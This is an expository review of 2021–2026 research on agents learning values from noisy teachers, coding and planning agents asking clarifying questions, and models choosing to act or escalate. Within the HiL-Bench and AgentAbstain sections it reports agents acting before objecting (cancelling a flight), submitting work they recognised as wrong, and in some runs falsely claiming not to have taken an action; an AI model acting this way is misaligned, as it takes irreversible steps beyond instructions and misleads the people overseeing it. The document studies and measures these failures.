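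What the agent should do can depend on how much more one thing is worth than another. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a system recommends AI conferences to a student for whom benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. At the first conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% about theory. At the second, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, with an average value per paper of 6.6 against 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, with 5.2 against 5.0. Application papers are worth the most in both cases, so even a perfectly reliable ranking of the three kinds would not settle the choice.

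This advantage of noisy teachers depends partly on which questions the agent can ask. A reliable professor who knew what each conference published could compare the two conferences for the agent. The agent would then not need to know the size of the gap or observe the professor's mistakes.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, tested a rule for choosing teachers. For each question, the system calculates how much each teacher's answer would improve its estimate of the reward function, averaged over the possible answers, and asks the teacher with the highest average. The researchers simulated 21 teachers with known $\beta$ values from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. The system had to learn how much each feature mattered.

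In 100 runs of 100 questions, each with a different set of true weights, this rule estimated the weights better than always asking the most reliable teacher, choosing a teacher at random or always asking a teacher with $\beta=1$. The system asked reliable teachers first, who quickly showed which restaurants were better, then noisier ones to learn by how much. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports the general idea by proving that noisy choices can reveal far more about a reward function than perfectly rational ones.

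The restaurant test probably overstates the practical benefit. Barnett and colleagues measured errors in the weights, not the quality of the recommendations. Doubling every weight would count as a large error but would not change which restaurant came first. Enough varied comparisons from a perfectly reliable teacher can reveal the ratios between the weights, but never their overall scale. Some of the gain from noisier teachers may have come from learning that scale, which a recommender doesn't need.

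### Active teacher selection

Barnett and colleagues' system only learned, without acting on what it learned, and its questions were free. Freedman and colleagues' agent must also decide when to stop asking and act. At each step, it either chooses an option, such as recommending a conference, or pays a fee to have a teacher compare two items. It sees what its choice produced, such as a paper about benchmarks, but can learn how much that was worth only from teachers. Freedman and colleagues assume that the teachers all share the same values but differ in $\beta$ and in price.

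Their method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, like CoBot's navigation. The agent keeps a probability for each possible combination of item values and conference contents. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of recommendations and questions, drawing the unknown facts from these probabilities. It then takes the first action of the most promising sequence and updates the probabilities with what it observes. Nobody has to specify in advance how long it should explore or which teacher it should use.

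The researchers tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The three professors had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the only penalty for asking a question was losing the recommendation the agent could have made that day. The baselines spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps mixing random recommendations with questions, then always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the highest average reward and learned the most accurate values. It asked fewer questions than the baselines at first but kept asking occasionally throughout. When the penalty for asking was larger, it asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference.

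These baselines were weak because they relied on the professor with $\beta=0.01$. That professor picks the better of two papers, worth 8 and 1, only 52% of the time. Querying the most reliable professor for a fixed period would have been a fairer comparison.

ATS also did much better when it could choose the professor than when a random one answered. Since two of the three professors answered almost at random, this result mainly shows the benefit of avoiding poor teachers and provides little evidence about learning from their mistakes. The professor with $\beta=0.01$ picks the better paper 50.75% of the time if the gap between the papers is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1, and the agent would need about 150,000 answers to estimate either rate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

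The second test was a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests took the place of teachers. PCR tests were the most reliable and the most expensive. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests, but it earned slightly less reward than a baseline that never tested anyone and chose randomly among two vaccines and no vaccine.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the baseline benefited by avoiding the penalty for testing, but avoiding the loss of steps to testing probably mattered more. In their model, a test reduces the reward by at most 0.31, but it also uses up a step that would earn about 6.1 on average under random choice. Giving everyone the best vaccine would earn 7.5 per step. If later rewards lose 1% of their value per step, as in the conference experiment, an agent that began with 20 PCR tests would only match random choice overall, even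 if it used the best vaccine from then on.

The researchers still prefer ATS because finding the best vaccine was a goal of the trial. That is sensible, but the reward should then include the benefit to patients after the trial, because otherwise the agent calculates that it will earn more reward by not learning.

### Teachers who know different things

Specialisation matters for judgements of values as it does for radiologists' diagnoses, but a single $\beta$ for each teacher ignores it. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let $\beta$ vary with the question. They simulated four teachers, each most reliable in a different part of a task, and used the teachers' comparisons to train agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk.

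In the walking task, the average final reward rose from 259 with randomly chosen teachers to 890 when each question went to the teacher most reliable for that question. In the balancing task, it rose from 396 to 756. The second gain is much less certain because there were only five runs per method, with standard deviations above 330.

Some questions were hard for every teacher because they compared behaviour from two different areas of expertise. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because many of these questions gave the system little information. When the researchers also favoured questions on which the system's predictions disagreed, the walking score was 939 and the balancing score was 794.

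In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's test, unlike Barnett and colleagues', the best choice was the most reliable teacher. One likely reason is that the training method did not adjust for who had answered, so it could not interpret a noisy teacher's mistakes correctly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also gave the system each teacher's true reliability for every question, but they point out that a system working with real people would have to estimate it.

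### Reliability or a larger gap?

That estimate is difficult because the noisy-choice formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. A teacher with $\beta=1$ judging a gap of 2 is right 88% of the time, and so is a teacher with $\beta=2$ judging a gap of 1. The agent cannot distinguish these two cases, however many answers to that question it collects.

Freedman and colleagues show that the agent can still compare teachers if they answer the same question. The logarithm of a teacher's odds of answering correctly equals $\beta$ times the gap in value between the options. If Ana is right 88% of the time and Ben 73%, their log odds are about 2 and 1, so Ana's $\beta$ is twice Ben's whatever the gap is. The comparison fails if they answer different questions, because Ana's higher score may only mean that hers were easier.

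The researchers simulated teachers with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1, estimated both values, and rescaled the larger estimate to exactly 1. They call the procedure accurate because the mean squared error was 0.061, but that means a typical error of about 0.25, which is large for a teacher whose true value is 0.01.

The overall scale of utilities matters when an agent must decide whether a question is worth asking. If it thinks the gap in utility between two options is 2 when it is 1, it will overestimate the harm of choosing wrongly and ask too many questions. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by assuming the agent knows the highest and lowest possible utilities. Designers could also include options with known values, such as sums of money, in the comparisons.

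### Disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that the teachers want the same things. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work, and Freedman and colleagues treat how to combine conflicting values as an open problem outside their model. Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's own preferences, but their simulated teachers all share one reward function.

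Suppose seven of ten people like spicy food and three dislike it, and each person, choosing between a spicy restaurant and a mild one, follows their own taste 99% of the time. About 70% of their choices will be for the spicy restaurant. A system that assumes everyone shares the same values could conclude that people slightly prefer spicy food and often choose by mistake, although each person has a clear preference and rarely makes a mistake.

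If the system then estimates each person's reliability, it may rate the three as worse than random and stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of $\beta$ could also correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system might systematically ignore certain groups. They suggest setting fairness limits on whom it asks and auditing the estimates.

Repeating questions can help separate disagreement from random error. Someone who makes random errors and is right 73% of the time will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time, while each of the three people who dislike spicy food will do so 98% of the time. People may remember their first answer, though, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

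People can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise cannot explain all of people's poor choices. For example, someone might always avoid a restaurant because of a false rumour about its kitchen. Showing them the hygiene report would be a better test than asking again, because it could correct the false belief without changing their taste.

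People can also change their answers because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who chooses noisily, using an estimate of their own reward function that approaches the true one over time. The total error over $T$ choices grows no faster than $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the bound on the average error halves when the number of choices quadruples. When learning from such a person, an agent should give later answers more weight and not treat a change of mind as evidence of carelessness.

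Once the agent has learned that people want different things, it can't decide what to do just by asking the most reliable person. If it is choosing dinner for one of the ten, it should learn from that person. If it is choosing for all of them, it might weigh how strongly each one feels, but their comparisons don't show this. Someone who picks mild food 99% of the time may care a great deal, or only a little and answer carefully. Asking how much each would pay provides a common unit, but a rich diner may offer more than a poorer one who cares more.

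## HiL-Bench: whether coding agents notice what they have not been told

An agent that learns values from teachers starts with a list of what it doesn't know, such as how much each kind of conference paper is worth. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, starts instead with a written request that may leave out something essential, and it has to notice the omission before it can ask anyone about it.

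*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in April 2026 by the AI data company Scale AI, tests whether coding agents notice what they have not been told. Most tests of coding agents give complete instructions and check only the result, so an agent that correctly guessed a missing detail would score as well as one that asked about it. HiL-Bench takes tasks with complete instructions, hides some of the details and gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated human questions. The agent can consult this human but makes every decision itself.

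### Planting the gaps

The benchmark has 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing test of programming skill. It also has 150 database tasks from BIRD, in which an agent turns a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, an average of 3.8 per task.

In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. One request is about "overcrowded" schools, for example, but neither the database nor its documentation defines the word. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for data from "the early days of the platform". The remaining 22% are contradictions. One request concerns patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. One software specification requires only the strongest confidence rating for each vulnerability, but also every rating that applies.

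Most gaps become apparent only during the work. An agent may open a database, find seven similar rating columns and have to realise that it can't tell which one the user means. The annotators were allowed to hide only details that an agent could not guess or find elsewhere in the files. They could not hide that a program should retry three times, for example, because an experienced programmer would guess that. Each gap also needs its own question, since the answer to one must not give away another.

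The designers discarded any task that agents could solve at least 5% of the time without asking. They also required that at least one model could solve each task at least 85% of the time when given all the missing details. An agent that fails one of the remaining tasks therefore probably failed because it didn't ask. But these checks also remove every task in which a reasonable guess would have worked, so the results can't show how often agents fail in ordinary work.

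The simulated human is an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, that compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". In a test on human-labelled questions, the model accepted 91% of the relevant ones. An agent that wrote a good question for each of four gaps would therefore get all four answers at the first attempt about 69% of the time. It could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would lower its score.

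### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions in two ways. Precision is the share of its questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and covers four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

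This prevents an agent from scoring well by flooding people with questions, but it can penalise thoroughness too heavily. On a task with four gaps, one agent might ask two relevant questions and guess the rest. Another might ask twelve and cover all four gaps. The first scores 67% and the second 50%, although only the second can finish the task correctly. If a question costs 5 and a wrong solution costs 100, as in the invoice example, the total is 110 for the first agent and 60 for the second. Ask-F1 includes neither cost, so it does not measure whether an agent weighs the harm of an error against the interruption. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this separately.

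### Solving tasks with and without the details

When agents had to decide whether to ask, they solved far fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing details. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% (101 tasks) to 1.3% (two tasks). All the agents had instructions to ask for help through the tool when they met something they couldn't resolve.

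These figures come from the detailed results, and the published summaries differ slightly. Elfeki and colleagues' April post reports best scores with the asking tool of 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists 39% and 9% for the models first tested. The researchers later added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The first three columns of figures below combine both kinds of task.

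| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Software tasks solved | Database tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 32% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 15% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 2% | 5% |

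A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is generous, since a user with three different answers would not know which one to trust. The leading models' scores have margins of error of about five percentage points, so the order at the top of the leaderboard is uncertain, though GPT-5.5's lead on software tasks is too large to be chance.

The agents notice more gaps than their success rates suggest, because they usually have to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it had the same chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. It actually solved 39% of the tasks. It asked about 35% of the gaps in software tasks, which have slightly fewer gaps, 3.55 on average. The same calculation gives about 7% for these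 tasks, and it solved 9%.

The calculation is rough, and it fails badly for GPT-5.4 on database tasks. It predicts a success rate under 1%, but the model solved 17% of the tasks, perhaps because it found all the gaps in some and none in many others. Where the calculation holds, a moderate improvement in asking could raise the success rate a lot. An agent with 90% recall would find all four gaps in at least one of three attempts 96% of the time.

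Software tasks were harder for most models. Scale AI suggests that strong habits from ordinary programming lead agents to fill the gaps with common patterns, while an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap. The figures fit this explanation, but the software tasks also differ in length and in where the annotators hid the gaps.

### Stuck, but submitting anyway

Elfeki and colleagues analysed more than 3,600 failed attempts and concluded that each family of models fails in a different way. Another language model sorted the failures into categories, and people checked samples of its classifications.

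GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that any information was missing. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column for economic resilience did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used it. In another, a user wanted mentorship badges, and the model dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. An agent that does not notice a gap has no reason to ask about it, and GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps.

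Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more often but less precisely, averaging 6.6 questions per database task, of which 36% were relevant. Elfeki and colleagues say its questions were usually too broad, but the simulated human rejects broad questions by design. A real colleague asked "what do you mean by a good school?" might mention both the rating column and the cut-off.

Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. The invoice agent would be doing the same if it wrote "I cannot verify this account" in its notes and then paid. Better calibration would not help such an agent, because its estimate of its own chance of error is already accurate enough to justify stopping.

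The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. The 45% refers to nine of 20 failures on database tasks, all from runs in which Claude had no human to ask. When it could ask a human, it submitted despite clear evidence of error in eight of 20 database failures. GPT-5.3 Codex did the same in 12 of 34, Gemini in 11 of 35 and GPT-5.4 in six of 21. Claude differed from the other models in saying the task was impossible before submitting, and it did so only on database tasks.

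The researchers describe these patterns as stable behaviour that each model learned in training. That may be true of a particular model, but the patterns seem to differ between models in the same family. GPT-5.5 asked about roughly 53% of the gaps, more than twice GPT-5.4's share, with the same precision.

### Rewarding good questions

If agents fail because nobody has trained them to ask, training should help. Elfeki and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model whose 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) make it small compared with the leading models.

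The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned the share of the gaps it had found. If it found three of four gaps and asked two irrelevant questions, its total reward was

$$3\times 0.3-2\times 0.1+\tfrac{3}{4}=1.45.$$

Under this reward, finding a new gap on a task with four gaps is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in all. A question is therefore worth asking if its chance $q$ of finding a new gap satisfies $0.55q>0.1(1-q)$, so $q$ must be above about 15%. The reward penalises extra questions less than Ask-F1 does. The agent that asked twelve questions and covered all four gaps would earn 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the agent that asked only two. Since an agent needs all the answers, the reward is arguably a better target than Ask-F1.

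To discourage agents from never asking, a rule denies the final bonus to any agent that finds no gaps. The rule has no effect, because that agent's share of gaps found is already zero. An agent that never asks still earns more than one that asks only irrelevant questions.

The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The models also solved more tasks, although the reward depended only on their questions. With 30 test tasks, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the gain in solved tasks is much less certain than the rise in Ask-F1.

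Training a model only on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved its questions about databases, though both gains were smaller than on the kind of task used in training. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve.

A simpler explanation could account for at least part of this. Every training and test task contained several gaps, planted according to the same rules. A model could improve on both kinds of task by learning to expect gaps and question vague wording. Precision improved as well as recall, so the model did not just learn to ask more, but neither measure shows what it would do with a complete request.

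### Requests with nothing missing

This matters because complete requests may be much more common at work. Suppose an agent asks four relevant questions and two irrelevant ones on every task with four gaps, for a precision of 67%. If it asks the same two irrelevant questions on complete tasks, and only one task in ten has gaps, then 100 tasks produce 40 relevant questions and 200 irrelevant ones. Its precision falls to 17% and its colleagues would probably start ignoring it, but its HiL-Bench score would be the same.

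*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) includes the complete tasks that HiL-Bench lacks. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, but the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for instance because necessary information is missing or two records conflict.

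An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always stops therefore scores 0%. If an agent acts at random with probability $p$, it passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have stopped, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude. HiL-Bench can't measure this difference, because the agent should stop to ask at some point in every task.

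On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. If the two abilities were unrelated, models would get both tasks right in about 48% of pairs, and they did so in 45.7%. Being able to do a task therefore did not help a model recognise when not to do it.

In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures to stop came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. Some agents objected only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs that called for stopping, the agent took the critical action and then claimed not to have taken it.

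GPT-5.5 found twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4 on HiL-Bench, but it scored only 33% to GPT-5.4's 50% on AgentAbstain's pairs with an ambiguous request. Each AgentAbstain category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so the lower score could be due to chance. It could also be that GPT-5.5 improved at asking about gaps in code but not at recognising ambiguity in general.

AgentAbstain counts a refusal as much as a question, and nobody answers the questions, so it doesn't measure whether they were useful. Another weakness is that software generated the tasks and their settings, although three people who each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

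### When real people answer

The simulated human in HiL-Bench correctly and immediately answers any question it accepts, so an agent never has to check an answer, wait for one or choose among several people. It also resolves contradictory requirements, which in a company may depend on who has the authority to decide.

Even a perfect questioner would do much worse with ordinary colleagues than with an oracle. If Ben had an 85% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, all four answers would be right only 52% of the time. Training with an oracle could also teach an agent to accept any answer it receives, including one that conflicts with the code.

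*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark that replaced the oracle with people. An agent was given planning tasks with incomplete records, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. A human operator held the missing facts, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. The operator answered the agent's questions, then accepted or rejected its plan, and the agent could revise a rejected plan up to twice. Nineteen people completed 79 sessions on 22 tasks, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent.

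The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions, compared with 6% when the operator supplied every fact at the start. After revisions, the 33% fell to 8%. People's answers averaged 24 characters. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary language model playing the operator left out the fact in 7% of such replies. Simulated people can therefore make recovering from a mistake look easier than it is.

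The researchers gave the participants notes containing the correct facts, a check of each plan and optional hints, so the study measured how fully people pass on what they know, not whether they know it. The participants had also agreed to sit at a computer and answer. Their expertise and availability were therefore much higher than an agent could expect in an office.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. They then tested four models with it on all 43 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is newer than any model in the HiL-Bench results above, did best, but its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, started with an impossible plan on 98% of them. When the models had all the facts at the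 start, their first plans were impossible on 5% to 28% of tasks.

### Which gaps are worth a question

Every planted gap in HiL-Bench matters, so an agent never has to decide whether a missing detail is worth asking about. Tang and colleagues included facts that don't affect the best plan and paired many of them with similar facts that do. They calculated how much each fact mattered using minimax regret:

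$$\Delta=\min_x\max\{\ell_0(x),\,\ell_1(x)\}.$$

Here $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ if the fact is false, and $\ell_1(x)$ is the loss if it is true. A plan that nobody can carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it is worse than the best one, capped at 1.

Suppose a vehicle's shortest delivery route is 100 km and gets it back at 11:00. If it has to be back by 10:00, the best route is 120 km. The short route has a loss of 0 without the deadline and 1 with it, while the long route has a loss of 0.2 without the deadline and 0 with it. The long route is the safer choice, so the regret is 0.2. If a second vehicle is always back by 9:30, a 10:00 deadline for it changes nothing, and the regret is 0.

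The models were only slightly more likely to learn facts that mattered than facts that didn't. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 41% of the similar ones that didn't. On 17 of the larger tasks, the figures were 37% and 39%. It asked an average of 11.2 questions per task there, but did not favour questions whose answers could change its plan.

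Regret does not depend on how likely a fact is to be true, but an agent with a limited number of questions should also consider that likelihood. If there is a 1% chance that the first vehicle has a deadline, the agent can take the short route without asking, at an expected loss of 0.01. If the chance is 50%, its best choice without asking is the long route, at an expected loss of 0.1. The regret is 0.2 in both cases, but an answer prevents ten times as much expected loss in the second.

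## Act or Escalate: whether language models weigh error against interruption

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether a language model weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of interrupting someone, a question HiL-Bench leaves out. In their April 2026 study, a model predicts a person's decision, then either acts on the prediction or escalates to that person.

### Five tasks with a stated accuracy

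The tasks use records of real human decisions. The model predicts whether a hotel guest will keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowdworkers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. In a fifth task, which the researchers report separately, it predicts which group of people a survey respondent would want a self-driving car to save. They tested eight models, two from each of four families. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, were small.

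Most prompts included a hint about accuracy. For example, the model might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to act or escalate. Because the hints varied in accuracy, the researchers could measure how each model's escalation rate changed with its chance of being right, without relying on the model's own estimate of that chance.

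They fitted a straight line to these rates to find each model's implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A model that followed the expected-cost rule with a threshold of $p^*$ would be treating an error as $1/(1-p^*)$ times as costly as an escalation. The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported thresholds.

| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
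|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right, which would be unjustified however bad an error would be.

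Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. But a low threshold is not in itself a mistake, because these prompts did not mention costs. The thresholds are also approximate, because they come from straight-line fits and some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

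The subject of the decision seems to matter too. On the moral dilemmas, Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time with the hint. Its implied threshold of 56% suggests it should have escalated fewer than half of these cases, but it escalated 68%. The other models escalated 84% to 98%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognised that these questions are inherently uncertain. Training that discourages models from making moral choices could produce the same result.

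### Two faults that look alike

An agent that escalates too rarely may be overestimating its own accuracy, or it may be giving too little weight to errors. Suppose an agent's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across its cases, and an error is four times as bad as an escalation. The agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%, which is half its cases.

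| Agent | Threshold it applies | Escalates, using its own estimate | Escalates, when told its true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Overestimates its accuracy by 10 points | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| Gives errors too little weight | 65% | 30% | 30% |
| Overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and gives errors too much weight | 85% | 50% | 70% |

The two agents in the middle rows behave identically until someone tells them their true accuracy. The last agent looks faultless because its mistakes cancel out, so improving only its calibration would make it start escalating 70% of its cases.

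Small shifts in the effective threshold do little harm here. A 10-point shift raises the average loss from errors and escalations by about 5%, while a 25-point shift raises it by a third.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the hints to separate the two faults. They measured how often the model escalated without a hint, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. They took this as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. For Mixtral 8x7B it averaged 97%, although the models' actual average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was therefore overconfident and very cautious, like the last agent in the table.

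GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. Errors this large can reverse many decisions, even when the average is nearly correct.

These estimates are indirect and rely on the assumption that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, not its threshold. They are also imprecise for a model whose escalation rate barely changes with accuracy, because a small difference in that rate then corresponds to a large difference in estimated accuracy.

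### Prompts and training

The researchers next told two models that a wrong action carries four times the penalty of an escalation, and counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
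| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was given the cost ratio and also reasoned more, whereas either change alone helped GPT-5-mini. More reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but made it escalate less. The results without the cost ratio are a weak baseline, because a model can't apply a ratio it hasn't been given. The tests with more reasoning also used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

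Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The examples came from the hotel, loan and Wikipedia tasks, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of tests, depending on the task and the wording of the costs. It scored 100% on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples.

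This shows that the procedure carries over to a new subject, but the film prompts still stated the accuracy and the cost ratio, so the model could do the same calculation. When the researchers removed the hint from the hotel and loan tasks, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

The model had learned in training to weigh costs but not to estimate its own accuracy, so even the 84% figure overstates how well it judges individual cases. If it assumed an accuracy of 80% every time, it would always act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and always escalate at 8 or more. That rule works well at the lowest and highest ratios, where the best choice is usually the same for every case. At a ratio of 4, where the best choice depends on the case, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

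### When stated confidence does not change the decision

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same fault in how models weigh the penalty for errors. They gave models difficult questions and let them abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when it is 100. The models still answered almost every question as the penalty rose, even when instructed to base the decision on their confidence.

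Wang and colleagues then applied the best decision rule to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

The researchers say this shows that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and failed to use it. That is partly right, but every model still scored below the zero that a program would earn by never answering. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. On these questions, the models judged their own accuracy poorly and also failed to act on those judgments, and the rule corrected only the failure to act.

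In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result. They first estimated GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it assigned to the answer choices. Then they asked the questions again and allowed it to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, mostly where its confidence had been low, with an implied confidence threshold of about 77%. They also told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, so this figure partly reflects the prompt's wording.

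To test whether confidence caused the decision to answer or abstain, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to resemble its activity on high-confidence or low-confidence questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence and a quarter from changes in how it used that confidence.

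The models also responded when Kumaran and colleagues told them to answer only above a certain confidence and otherwise seek advice from an oracle. The results may differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because these instructions gave the threshold as a percentage, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is uncertain. Wording did matter for Gemma, which hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

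A designer can avoid some of this by having ordinary software calculate the threshold and decide whether to act or escalate, but the software still needs a good estimate of the chance that the model is right.

### A limit on missed help

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (June 2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues use a separate program to oversee the agent and decide when to ask for help. The program's designers limit how often the agent may act alone when help would have materially improved its result, rather than setting a penalty for each error and question. The program then asks for help as rarely as possible within that limit.

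Let $a$ be 1 if the agent asks for help and 0 if it acts alone, and let $g$ be 1 if help would materially improve the result. The program should

$$\text{minimise } P(a=1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(a=0\mid g=1)\le\alpha.$$

The second probability is the missed-support error. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the agent may miss at most a fifth of the cases where help would have made a material difference.

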